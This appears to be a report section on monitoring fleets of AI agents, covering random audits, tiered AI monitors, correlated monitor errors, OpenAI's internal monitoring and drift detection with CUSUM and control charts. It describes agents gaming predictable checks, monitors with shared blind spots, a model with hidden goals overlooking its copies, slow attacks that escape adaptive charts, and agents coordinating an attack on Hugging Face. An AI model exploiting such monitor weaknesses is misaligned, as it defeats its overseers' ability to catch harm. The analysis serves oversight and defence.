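If agents do respond to the risk of detection, they respond to the risk they perceive. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The alert came a week after the message board that the agents had used to coordinate had wound down, so detection did not help stop them. The paper suggests planting honeytokens, false pieces of data that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Their possible presence might make agents more cautious, and the alarm works even if it doesn't. For purchasing agents, the equivalent would be a fake supplier that the operator runs. A payment to this supplier would identify the agent that made it, so a reviewer wouldn't have to read any traces to find that agent.

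Agents that can predict checks may behave well only when they expect one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warning signs. Sampling at a fixed interval, as routers do when they take every Nth packet, would be a bad model here because an agent might learn the pattern. There is also little theory on how best to audit agents that adapt. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal policies for strategic agents but leaves open the case in which the auditor sometimes makes mistakes, as human reviewers normally do.

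Operators can also penalise people, whose response to penalties is better understood than that of agents. Bodkin and colleagues would not discipline individuals who fail a comprehension audit, but they would withdraw a unit's permission to release anything if it failed repeatedly. They cite 1996 experimental evidence that people who feel accountable for decisions check more and rely less blindly on automation. In the invented fleet, a team could lose the right to run purchasing agents if random checks kept finding unauthorised contracts. This would give its managers a reason to restrict or reconfigure the agents, whether or not the agents can be deterred.

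### Fewer agents or different rewards

An operator that can't measure its agents' work well could also run fewer of them. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models an operator that chooses the number of agents and how strongly to reward them. The operator sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output and rewards each agent with a share of it. Ray assumes the agents are risk-averse because a very low payoff might use up an agent's budget and shut it down.

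If the number of agents is fixed, an operator should reward them less strongly when measurement is noisier, because the rewards then depend more on luck. If the operator can also choose the number, it should run a smaller team, and the rewards change less. They don't change at all if the variance of the measurement error grows as a power of team size, n^γ with γ above 1. With γ = 2, for example, the reward is always half the value of the output, and doubling the typical measurement error halves the best team size, such as from 1,000 agents to 500.

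The result requires the variance of the team's measurement error to grow faster than the number of agents. If the agents' errors are independent, the variance grows only in proportion to the number of agents (γ = 1), a case Ray excludes. The model then has no best team size, and adding agents is always worthwhile. With γ = 2, the errors behave as if they all moved together, which is plausible if one faulty monitor scores copies of the same model. Ray's agents are identical, respond to payments and produce output that varies in quantity, so the model does not cover a rare harmful payment. The work is theoretical and includes no experiment on real agents.

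Ray then adds a supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent, that spends resources to make the measurement more precise. A cheaper supervisor justifies a larger team. But when measurement gets harder for reasons outside anyone's control, the operator should shrink the team and reward the supervisor less, because a smaller team needs less supervision. With γ = 2, hiring a supervisor is worthwhile only if the best team size with one is more than twice the best size without one.

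## How much of the work can AI monitors take over?

Ten reviewers can't read the invented fleet's 200,000 daily actions, but an AI monitor can. Running one costs money, and it makes mistakes, so operators usually arrange their checks in tiers:

1. Fixed rules let through whatever can do little harm, such as opening a catalogue page.
2. A cheap monitor checks everything else and flags what looks suspicious.
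3. A more capable and more expensive monitor examines only what the cheap one flagged, and clears most of it.
4. Humans decide the cases that remain.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. That system's first layer used little computation and quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples, which left the heavier computation for ambiguous ones.

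Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI monitor for coding agents. By default, Claude Code asked its user before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit its own project without a check. For anything riskier, a model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a human takes over.

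### What tiers save

With two monitors, the average cost of checking an action is

c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and e is the share of actions that get both.

This is largely how Anthropic cut the overhead of its constitutional classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the overhead from 1,000 random exchanges on Claude.ai, so the figure could be different for a fleet with much longer traces.

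To save compute, the initial system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sent only about 10% of traffic to its second-stage model. The first-stage model checked every exchange and used about a third as much compute as the second. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

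They replaced the first-stage model with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that Claude already computes when it writes a reply. They estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the first stage now needed almost no extra computation and passed on only 5.5% of traffic, the average computation fell to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been.

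| Classifier system | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two tiers of separate models | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two tiers, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

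Only part of the saving came from using tiers, because an updated and better-optimised second-stage model cut the cost to a third by itself. The improvement in security is less certain than the saving, because testers found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first system's rate they would have found 3.7 on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

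An operator that rents its model usually can't read the model's activations, so it can't run a probe and has to pay for a separate first check. Anthropic estimated that using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen everything for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25% to Sonnet's running cost. Purchases may also be harder to judge than questions about weapons, because the same payment can be right for one task and wrong for another.

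A probe can work well in front of a larger model. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a probe for Google's Gemini passed about 8% of traffic to a larger classifier and did better than that classifier alone. The hardest part was moving from short inputs to long ones, which would matter for agents because their traces can be very long.

The expensive monitor reviews only the actions that the cheap one flags, so it can't catch what the cheap one misses. It can also wrongly clear dangerous actions that it does review. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it cleared about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first check had caught.

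In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code changes hasn't necessarily authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history. A more capable monitor may interpret such instructions better, and the operator can help by recording more precisely what each agent may do.

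### False alarms when harm is rare

The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any check. If the base rate is b, the monitor catches a share t of harmful actions and its false positive rate is f, the share of its alarms that are real is

bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f)

In the invented fleet, 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful (b = 0.0001). If a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, only 0.9% of the actions it flags would be harmful. The table below shows what different monitors would produce in a day. Its last two rows apply auto mode's test results from coding to this purchasing fleet, although the two kinds of work may differ a great deal.

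| Monitor (illustration) | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Time ten reviewers have per alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless actions | 18 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 18 | 2 | 200 | 16.5 minutes |
| Auto mode's quick verdict | 18.7 | 1.3 | 17,000 | 13 seconds |
| Auto mode with the second look | 16.6 | 3.4 | 800 | 4.4 minutes |

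The monitor in the first row raises about 2,018 alarms a day, more than the 1,800 that the reviewers can read at two minutes each. If they read 1,800 of its alarms, they would still see about 16 harmful actions a day, whereas a random sample would show them one every five or six days. But they would also read more than 100 false alarms for each real one, and tired reviewers may dismiss the real one too.

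If the false positive rate is reduced to 0.1%, one alarm in 12 is real and the reviewers have over 16 minutes for each alarm, long enough to phone a supplier or read a short contract. For this fleet, a tenfold cut in false alarms may be more useful than catching the last two harmful actions. Auto mode's second look similarly removes about 16,200 false alarms a day but misses two more harmful actions.

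Not every alarm has to go to a person. Auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. With 800 false alarms a day among 1,000 agents, each agent would average less than one. This works when the agent has another way to finish its task, such as ordering the same chairs from an approved supplier, but not when the monitor blocks a genuine invoice that the company has to pay.

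### The misses nobody sees

Reviewers soon notice a high false positive rate because they have to read the alarms, but they don't see what the monitor misses. In the first two rows of the table, the monitor misses two harmful actions a day among the nearly 200,000 actions it doesn't flag, or about 1 in 100,000.

By the rule of three, the company would need to check about 300,000 unflagged actions and find no problems to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. With the 0.1% monitor, reviewers would have time for about 1,580 of these checks a day after handling alarms, so the work would take about 190 working days.

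Testing the monitor on actions already known to be harmful is much quicker, but the result depends heavily on which actions the testers choose. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data. With only 52 real actions in the sample, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

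Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test in which 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went through. An operator would be unwise to assume that any of these rates applies to its own agents. The invented company could instead set up fake suppliers and false invoices and count how many payments its monitor catches, though this would measure detection only for the kinds of fraud the company had thought to imitate.

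### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reads the whole trace, including the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI sends the more serious cases to a human within 30 minutes. At that time the monitor checked actions after the agent had taken them, but according to IT Brief Australia, faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check them beforehand.

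IT Brief Australia reports that the system monitored tens of millions of traces in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues hidden goals. Such behaviour may not have occurred, or the monitor may have missed it.

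The uncovered 0.1% amounts to tens of thousands of traces, which came mainly from custom or local setups and so aren't a random sample. Coverage also depends on which traffic the operator counts. The 99.9% figure applied to internal coding, and OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its training infrastructure only after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't. If employees' reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, they would give a good estimate of the miss rate. With 30 reports, all flagged, the rule of three would put the miss rate at no more than about 10%.

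Comparing a monitor's flags with employees' reports can expose a monitor that misses obvious misbehaviour, but it can't show how well the monitor detects what people overlook. Employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to detect too. Suppose 100 traces contain misbehaviour, obvious in 40 and subtle in 60, and the monitor flags all the obvious cases but only 15 of the subtle ones. If employees report ten of the obvious cases, the monitor will have flagged all ten and found another 45, yet missed 45 subtle ones.

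### When monitors make the same mistakes

An operator could try to catch more by adding a second monitor. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, both still miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

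m² + r × m(1 − m)

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found an average pairwise agreement of 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent ones from different model families. If misses were correlated to the same degree, the results for the invented fleet would be:

| Correlation between misses (illustration) | Share of harmful actions that both monitors miss | Harmful actions that both miss per day |
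| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.18 | 2.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 2 |

So adding a second monitor may help less when the monitors are better. It also adds false alarms if either monitor can raise an alarm. If their errors were independent and each had a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fleet would have about 400 false alarms a day instead of 200. If the company acted only when both monitors raised an alarm, false alarms would almost disappear, but the share of harmful actions caught would fall from 90% to 81%.

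Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

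A vote among several models may be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer didn't always win the vote.

A standard formula estimates how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth:

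n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study that applied this approach to nine leading models from seven families and found that they provided only about two effective votes. By the formula, an average correlation of 0.44 would produce this result. The paper also reports a proof that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole panel is wrong. For example, if three monitors each miss 10% of actions and every pair jointly misses 1%, the share missed by all three could be anywhere from 0% to 1%. If their errors were fully independent, it would be 0.1%.

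A human can also be a poor backup for a monitor. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers stopped only six. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16.

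This study compares Anthropic's own product with people working in a test environment, who may have cared less than they would about their own code. They were also approving a stream of mostly harmless requests, whereas a fleet's reviewers might concentrate on a few flagged cases. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

Giving monitors different evidence is one way to make their errors less alike. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tests this on payments with 12 small monitors from four model families. Each monitor reads one of three independent sources, such as the invoice, the company's own record of the supplier or the supplier's website. Zanolini compares counting votes with a rule that allows a payment only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. The two-source rule was as safe as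 the best vote-counting rule, but blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. For an operator with 5,000 correct payments a day, that would be 45 blocked instead of 370.

In the worst case that Zanolini tested, no rule for combining the 12 monitors was both safe and able to let correct payments through. Adding a conventional program that compares fields in the records solved the problem in the cases tested. But a purchase that should not have been made can still pass if all its records match, so somebody also has to check that the company wanted the goods.

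Monitors can also differ in how they detect harm. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers, and that their errors were more independent. Auto mode's classifier judges the user's messages and the agent's actions without seeing the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it that a bad action is justified. A monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a harmful plan before any action looks suspicious, so Anthropic regards the two types as complementary.

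### Should the strongest model be the monitor?

A weak monitor may not understand what a capable agent is doing. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, the best small monitor scored 0.23 on a measure of detection, while two larger ones scored 0.78 and 0.80. Combining several weak monitors may not close this gap, particularly if they miss the same difficult cases. This supports OpenAI's decision to use its strongest model, even though the computing is expensive. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it later extended monitoring to all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, at "significant compute cost".

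The strongest model available as a monitor may also be the one that runs the agents. If it misreads a spending limit as an agent, it may misread the same limit as a monitor. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. This happened because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer.

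Shared blind spots are a problem even if the model is trying to be helpful. A model with hidden goals might also deliberately overlook misconduct by its copies. Research on AI control, which studies how to oversee models that may be untrustworthy, therefore often uses monitors that are too weak to scheme. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites work in which a combination of a trusted weak model, an untrusted strong model and expensive human oversight performed much better than any one of them alone. OpenAI also runs several monitors, including older models, over the same traces. This may help, but Kim and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether a different model from the same company is a fully independent check.

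### What an alarm is worth

A monitor is useful only if its alarms lead to better decisions. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show this for monitors that predict when an agent will fail, so that the operator can restart it. Suppose an agent has a chance q of succeeding if it continues, and a fresh attempt has a chance p. The monitor catches a share t of the attempts that would fail and falsely flags a share f of those that would succeed. If every alarm triggers a restart, the success rate changes by

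(1 − q)tp − qf(1 − p)

The first term is the gain from attempts that a restart rescues from failure. The second subtracts the attempts that would have succeeded but fail after an unnecessary restart.

With q = 50%, t = 90% and f = 10%, the monitor is right 90% of the time. If a fresh attempt never succeeds, using this monitor lowers the success rate by five percentage points. If a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, using it raises the success rate by 35 points. The operator therefore can't predict from the monitor's accuracy alone whether using it will raise or lower the success rate.

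Jain and Vedam also examined real attempts by coding agents to fix software problems. Restarting after 16 steps appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 points, but the gain came from a single failed attempt. The same rule lowered another model's success rate by 42 points. They propose a statistical audit that recommends restarting or continuing only when the evidence clearly favours one, and otherwise abstains. It abstained in all 103 comparisons with data on agents still running. The study covered only 19 tasks from one software project, with five attempts for each combination of task and model. The results therefore mainly show how much evidence such decisions need.

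The same reasoning applies to the purchasing fleet, where an alarm is valuable if someone can still stop the payment. Suppose each harmful action costs the company $2,000, each false alarm costs $5 in reviewers' time and delays, and the company has enough reviewers to read every alarm. With 18 true and 2,000 false alarms a day, and a share s of the true ones handled in time, the monitor's daily value before computing costs is

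18 × $2,000 × s − 2,000 × $5

The company gains $8,000 a day if reviewers stop half of the harmful actions that the monitor catches, but loses $1,000 a day if they stop only a quarter. At the lower rate, a monitor that caught all 20 harmful actions would improve the result by only $1,000 a day, while holding flagged payments long enough for reviewers to stop half of the harmful ones would improve it by $9,000.

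## What goes wrong when the environment does not stay fixed?

A monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless actions in March may flag 0.5% of them in June, even if nobody has changed it. Calculations of sample sizes, error rates and the value of an alarm all assume stationarity, which means that the probabilities behind the data stay the same over time. Drift is a change in the agents, their tasks or their surroundings that makes earlier measurements misleading. A lot of drift is likely when a fleet's agents buy from strangers.

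### Sources of drift

The operator causes some of the drift when it gives its agents new models, prompts or tools. For example, if the company behind the invented fleet switches its agents from card payments to instant bank transfers, a mistaken payment that the card company would have reversed becomes final. An operator that rents its model may not know that the model has changed. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can shift while its public name stays the same. An update that makes a model invent fewer facts may also make it refuse more requests.

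Websites, prices and trading partners change. If a supplier starts listing chairs in boxes of four, an ordering routine that has worked for months may buy 1,600 chairs instead of 400. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that agents rely on, describes how changes in tools and data formats can break a skill that nobody has altered. Attackers can exploit this by manipulating an agent's surroundings without altering the agent itself. The survey found that current systems rarely check for such changes in advance.

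Agents with a memory also change as they work. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time. Agents that kept the first answer they learned soon fell to about 20% accuracy on these questions, no better than guessing. Agents that favoured recent answers did much better, but their behaviour never settled. Freezing agents' memories therefore doesn't solve the problem if they need current information. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation and is weak evidence of how fast real agents change.

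Other people may also adapt to the agents. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. If a bank charges a borrower more because a model predicts a default, the higher payments make a default more likely. A prediction can also defeat itself, for example when drivers avoid a road because an app predicted a traffic jam there.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data produced by deploying a model with parameters θ. If a developer trains a new model on data from the old one's deployment, D(θ₀), deploying the new model changes the distribution to D(θ₁), which it was not trained on. Retraining shifts the data again. Ideally, the process settles at an equilibrium where the model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces.

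In the invented fleet, the monitor might learn from past cases that most fake suppliers have websites less than a month old. Once it blocks those suppliers, fraudsters buy older websites, and the monitor catches a smaller share of the fraud. Retraining it on the new cases prompts them to adapt again. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), an overview of the field, distinguishes learning a pattern from steering the people who produce it. A company that buys half of a supplier's paper might steer the supplier towards an invoice format that is hard to fake, but a small customer probably couldn't.

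Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decisions depend on the policies they face, so a statistical relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. The usual example is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern of lower unemployment when inflation was higher. A government that raises inflation to create jobs may not create them, because firms and workers come to expect the inflation and change their behavior.

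An operator can make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose 95% of a company's past fraud losses came from payments above $1,000. The company might expect reviewing all of these payments to prevent up to 95% of future losses. But once fraudsters notice the limit, they will send invoices for $990.

### What stops holding

Ashby's table assigns a fixed outcome to each combination of disturbance and response. A new kind of fraud adds a row, which the operator can handle if it knows about the fraud. But a change in the environment can also alter existing cells. For example, paying invoices from an approved supplier may be safe until someone takes over the supplier's email account, after which paying an invoice that looks the same loses the company money. The entropy form of the law also assumes that the probability of each disturbance stays the same.

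Random sampling measures the average harm rate over the sampled period. If the fleet's harm rate is 1 in 10,000 for 12 working days and then 1 in 1,000 for five, a sample from all 17 days will on average give a rate of about 1 in 2,700. This is too high for the first period and much too low for the second, which is the one the operator has to deal with.

A monitor's threshold depends on the scores that the monitor gave in the past. Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless and harmful actions each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The operator sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions and catches 90% of harmful ones. Then a new model makes the agents describe their purchases differently, which moves all the scores by half a standard deviation:

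| Change in all scores (illustration) | False alarms per day | Harmful actions missed per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 2 |
| Half a standard deviation up | 960 | 0.7 |
| Half a standard deviation down | 33 | 4.3 |

Reviewers will notice an upward shift within hours because the queue grows. A downward shift is more dangerous because the queue shrinks, and the operator may conclude that the agents have become safer even though the monitor now misses more than twice as many harmful actions.

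### Precision and freshness

If the fleet changes often, reviewers may never check enough actions by one version to learn much about it. With ten reviewers and 1,800 checks a day, the rule of three gives these limits:

| Working days between changes (illustration) | Checks on one version | Highest harm rate compatible with a clean record | Harmful actions per day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
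| 1 | 1,800 | 1 in 600 | 333 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 67 |
| 17 | 30,600 | About 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 60 | 108,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 6 |

A company that updates its agents every five working days can therefore never show by sampling that a version's harm rate is below 1 in 3,000. It reaches even that limit only on the fifth day, just before it replaces the version.

The company could combine checks on several versions if it assumes that those versions behave alike. This may be reasonable after a small correction to a prompt, but it isn't after a switch to a new model. The company could also update less often, but known faults might then stay in place for longer. It can't stop suppliers from changing their websites or fraudsters from changing their methods, so it still needs a way to notice unannounced changes.

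### Detecting a change

Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. One of its main methods is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from the 1950s. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, used it to look for sudden shifts in stock prices. CUSUM keeps a running score W, which starts at zero and changes after each observation:

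Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(probability of the observation after the change ÷ its probability before the change))

Observations that are more likely after the change than before it raise the score, and the others lower it, though never below zero. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Stopping the score at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

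For example, the invented company might want to know if its harm rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Each harmful action that reviewers find raises the score by log 10, or 2.30, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.0009. After the change, the score gains an average of

0.001 × 2.3026 − 0.999 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0014

per check. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two situations, and it measures how much evidence of the change one check provides. To a first approximation, the detection delay is

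log(mean checks between false alarms) ÷ KL divergence

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why. The fewer false alarms a company allows, the more evidence it needs before raising an alarm, and the KL divergence determines how fast that evidence accumulates. If the company allows one false alarm per 180,000 checks, or one every 100 working days, the required evidence is log 180,000 = 12.1. Detection then takes about 8,600 checks, or 4.8 days, during which the fleet takes about 950 harmful actions. If the company updates its agents every five days, a version ten times as harmful as the last could be almost due for replacement before the alarm goes off.

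This approximation is cautious. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko note that a threshold equal to the logarithm is high enough to keep false alarms within the limit, but a lower one may also be enough. For the invented fleet, a threshold of about 4.2 still gives only one false alarm per 180,000 checks on average. Two harmful actions within about 440 checks, or three within about 3,000, reach it. At this threshold, detection takes about 2,900 checks, or 1.6 days, during which the fleet takes about 320 harmful actions.

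Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the harm rate only doubles, to 2 in 10,000, the KL divergence is about 0.00004, and the first-order formula gives a delay of 313,000 checks, or 174 working days.

The operator also has to decide in advance which change to look for. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko warn that a wrong guess can greatly delay detection. If the rate of harmful actions rose to 3 in 10,000, the fleet's harm would triple. But with the scores above, the score would still fall on average, because the increase from one harmful action every 3,333 checks would be smaller than the total decrease from the harmless ones in between. An alarm would then depend on several harmful actions occurring close together by chance.

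More informative observations shorten the detection delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses 33 measurements to detect when a language model starts inventing things. It estimates that each token after the invention starts provides about 3.5 units of evidence, 2,500 times as much as one of the reviewers' checks. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens.

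The invented company could apply CUSUM to its monitor's alarms instead of its reviewers' findings. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones raises about 218 alarms a day at first and about 380 after the harm rate rises tenfold. Each action the monitor checks provides less evidence than one checked by a human, but the monitor covers all 200,000 actions a day. If CUSUM is set to give one false alarm per 100 days, it detects the rise in about a third of a day, to a first-order approximation, without anyone reading a trace. The fleet takes about 70 harmful actions in that time.

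Counting alarms is a quick way to discover that something has changed, but someone still has to read traces to find out what the change means and whether it matters. For example, if a supplier redesigns its website and the monitor's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.18%, the number of alarms rises too, even though the agents are no more harmful.

Basic CUSUM also assumes that observations are independent and follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these assumptions are too simple for language models, whose outputs depend on what came before and may keep changing after the first shift. A fleet whose agents remember earlier purchases has the same problem.

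### When the baseline moves

If normal behaviour keeps changing, the operator can update its definition of normal. Helm and colleagues compare the two approaches using control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement is too many standard deviations from the average of a reference period. They first reduce the behaviour of all the agents at each step to a single number, based on how similar the agents' answers are to one another and to earlier answers.

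In the simulation with changing answers, limits calculated once from an early period produced repeated false alarms because the agents kept learning. When Helm and colleagues recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps, most of the alarms disappeared.

They then made one agent attack the others by giving a meaningless stock phrase in up to 75% of its answers. When this change took place over ten steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the limits shifted with the agents' behaviour and the attack largely escaped detection. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy, which partly recovered after the sudden one.

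Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow attacker can evade any adaptive chart of this kind while shifting the system's behaviour by any amount up to a limit. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow attacks. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they replaced the language model with a simpler program in the repeated trials to save money.

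The same thing could happen in the invented fleet without an attacker. If the company compares each week's harm with the previous week's and accepts increases of up to 10%, harm can grow almost tenfold in 24 weeks, from 20 harmful actions a day to nearly 200, without setting off an alarm. The company would do better to use moving limits for ordinary behaviour, such as which products its agents buy, and a fixed limit for harm. At $2,000 each, 200 harmful actions a day would lose the company $400,000, which is unacceptable even if last week's losses were similar. But the company needs human checks to estimate harm, so a fixed limit brings back the delays of sampling.

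### Methods that assume less

Some newer methods give guarantees without assuming that the data follow a stable pattern. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that proposes decisions one after another, each with a confidence score. A reviewer checks every decision whose score is below a threshold, plus a small random share γ of the rest.

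The threshold moves in response to the errors that reviewers find. An error in a random spot check raises it sharply, because for each such error there are probably about 1/γ similar ones, most of which nobody has checked. An error below the threshold lowers it slightly, because the reviewers were already checking decisions of that kind. The operator chooses the share α of errors that may escape review, and the expected share that does escape stays close to it:

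|share of errors that escape − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) ÷ expected number of errors

Here η sets how far the threshold moves after each error. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are useless or the AI system adapts to earlier audits.

But the guarantee doesn't limit the number of audits. If the scores contain no information about errors, the operator has to check about 90% of all decisions to miss no more than 10% of the errors. In the invented fleet, that would mean 180,000 checks a day and 1,000 reviewers. So the operator no longer has to assume that its confidence scores are good, but it needs enough reviewers in case they are bad.

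The formula's guarantee is also weak when errors are rare, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. If the invented company spot-checks 0.5% of decisions, which takes about 1,000 of its 1,800 daily checks, the 1/γ term alone is 200. The formula then guarantees that the actual share of escaping errors is within five percentage points of the target only after at least 4,000 harmful actions, or 200 days.

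Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that limits uncaught errors as a share of all decisions. Its margin shrinks as the number of decisions grows, and the fleet makes far more of these. After 100 days, the 1/γ term would add 1 in 100,000 to the operator's target, which is still a tenth of the fleet's total harm rate.

They also tested the main method on tasks where errors were much more common. In two collections of responses to dangerous requests, for example, human judges had rated 30% and 21% of the responses unsafe. An AI model supplied the confidence scores. The share of unsafe responses that escaped review was usually close to the target, though two of the three versions of the method slightly exceeded it on the second collection.

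The theory assumes that every audit costs the same and that the reviewer always recognises an error and corrects it. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they check, a system with a target of missing 10% of errors will miss 55%, which is the half they can't recognise plus 10% of the rest. The reviewer must also be able to undo the error or catch it before it takes effect.

Time-uniform monitoring addresses a different weakness of ordinary tests. If an operator runs a test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and acts on the first alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm rises above 5% and keeps growing. A time-uniform monitor keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm during a deployment below a fixed limit, such as 5%, however often the operator checks. It can also compare the record with many possible harm rates at once, so the operator doesn't have to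 guess how large a change will be.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) tested such a monitor on AI agents under attack. Across 48 matched runs, the monitor cut average security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment of 24 tasks. Part of this reduction came from stopping the agents, which completed only 12.21 tasks on average, but violations per task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31. The guarantee requires reliable records of which tasks ended in a violation, a harm rate that stays below an agreed level when nothing is wrong, and a permanent stop after an alarm. It does not protect against irreversible harm that happens before the alarm.

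For the hypothetical company, reliable records are the hardest of these conditions to meet, because humans check only 0.9% of actions. Permanently stopping all 1,000 agents at once would also be expensive.

### Selection

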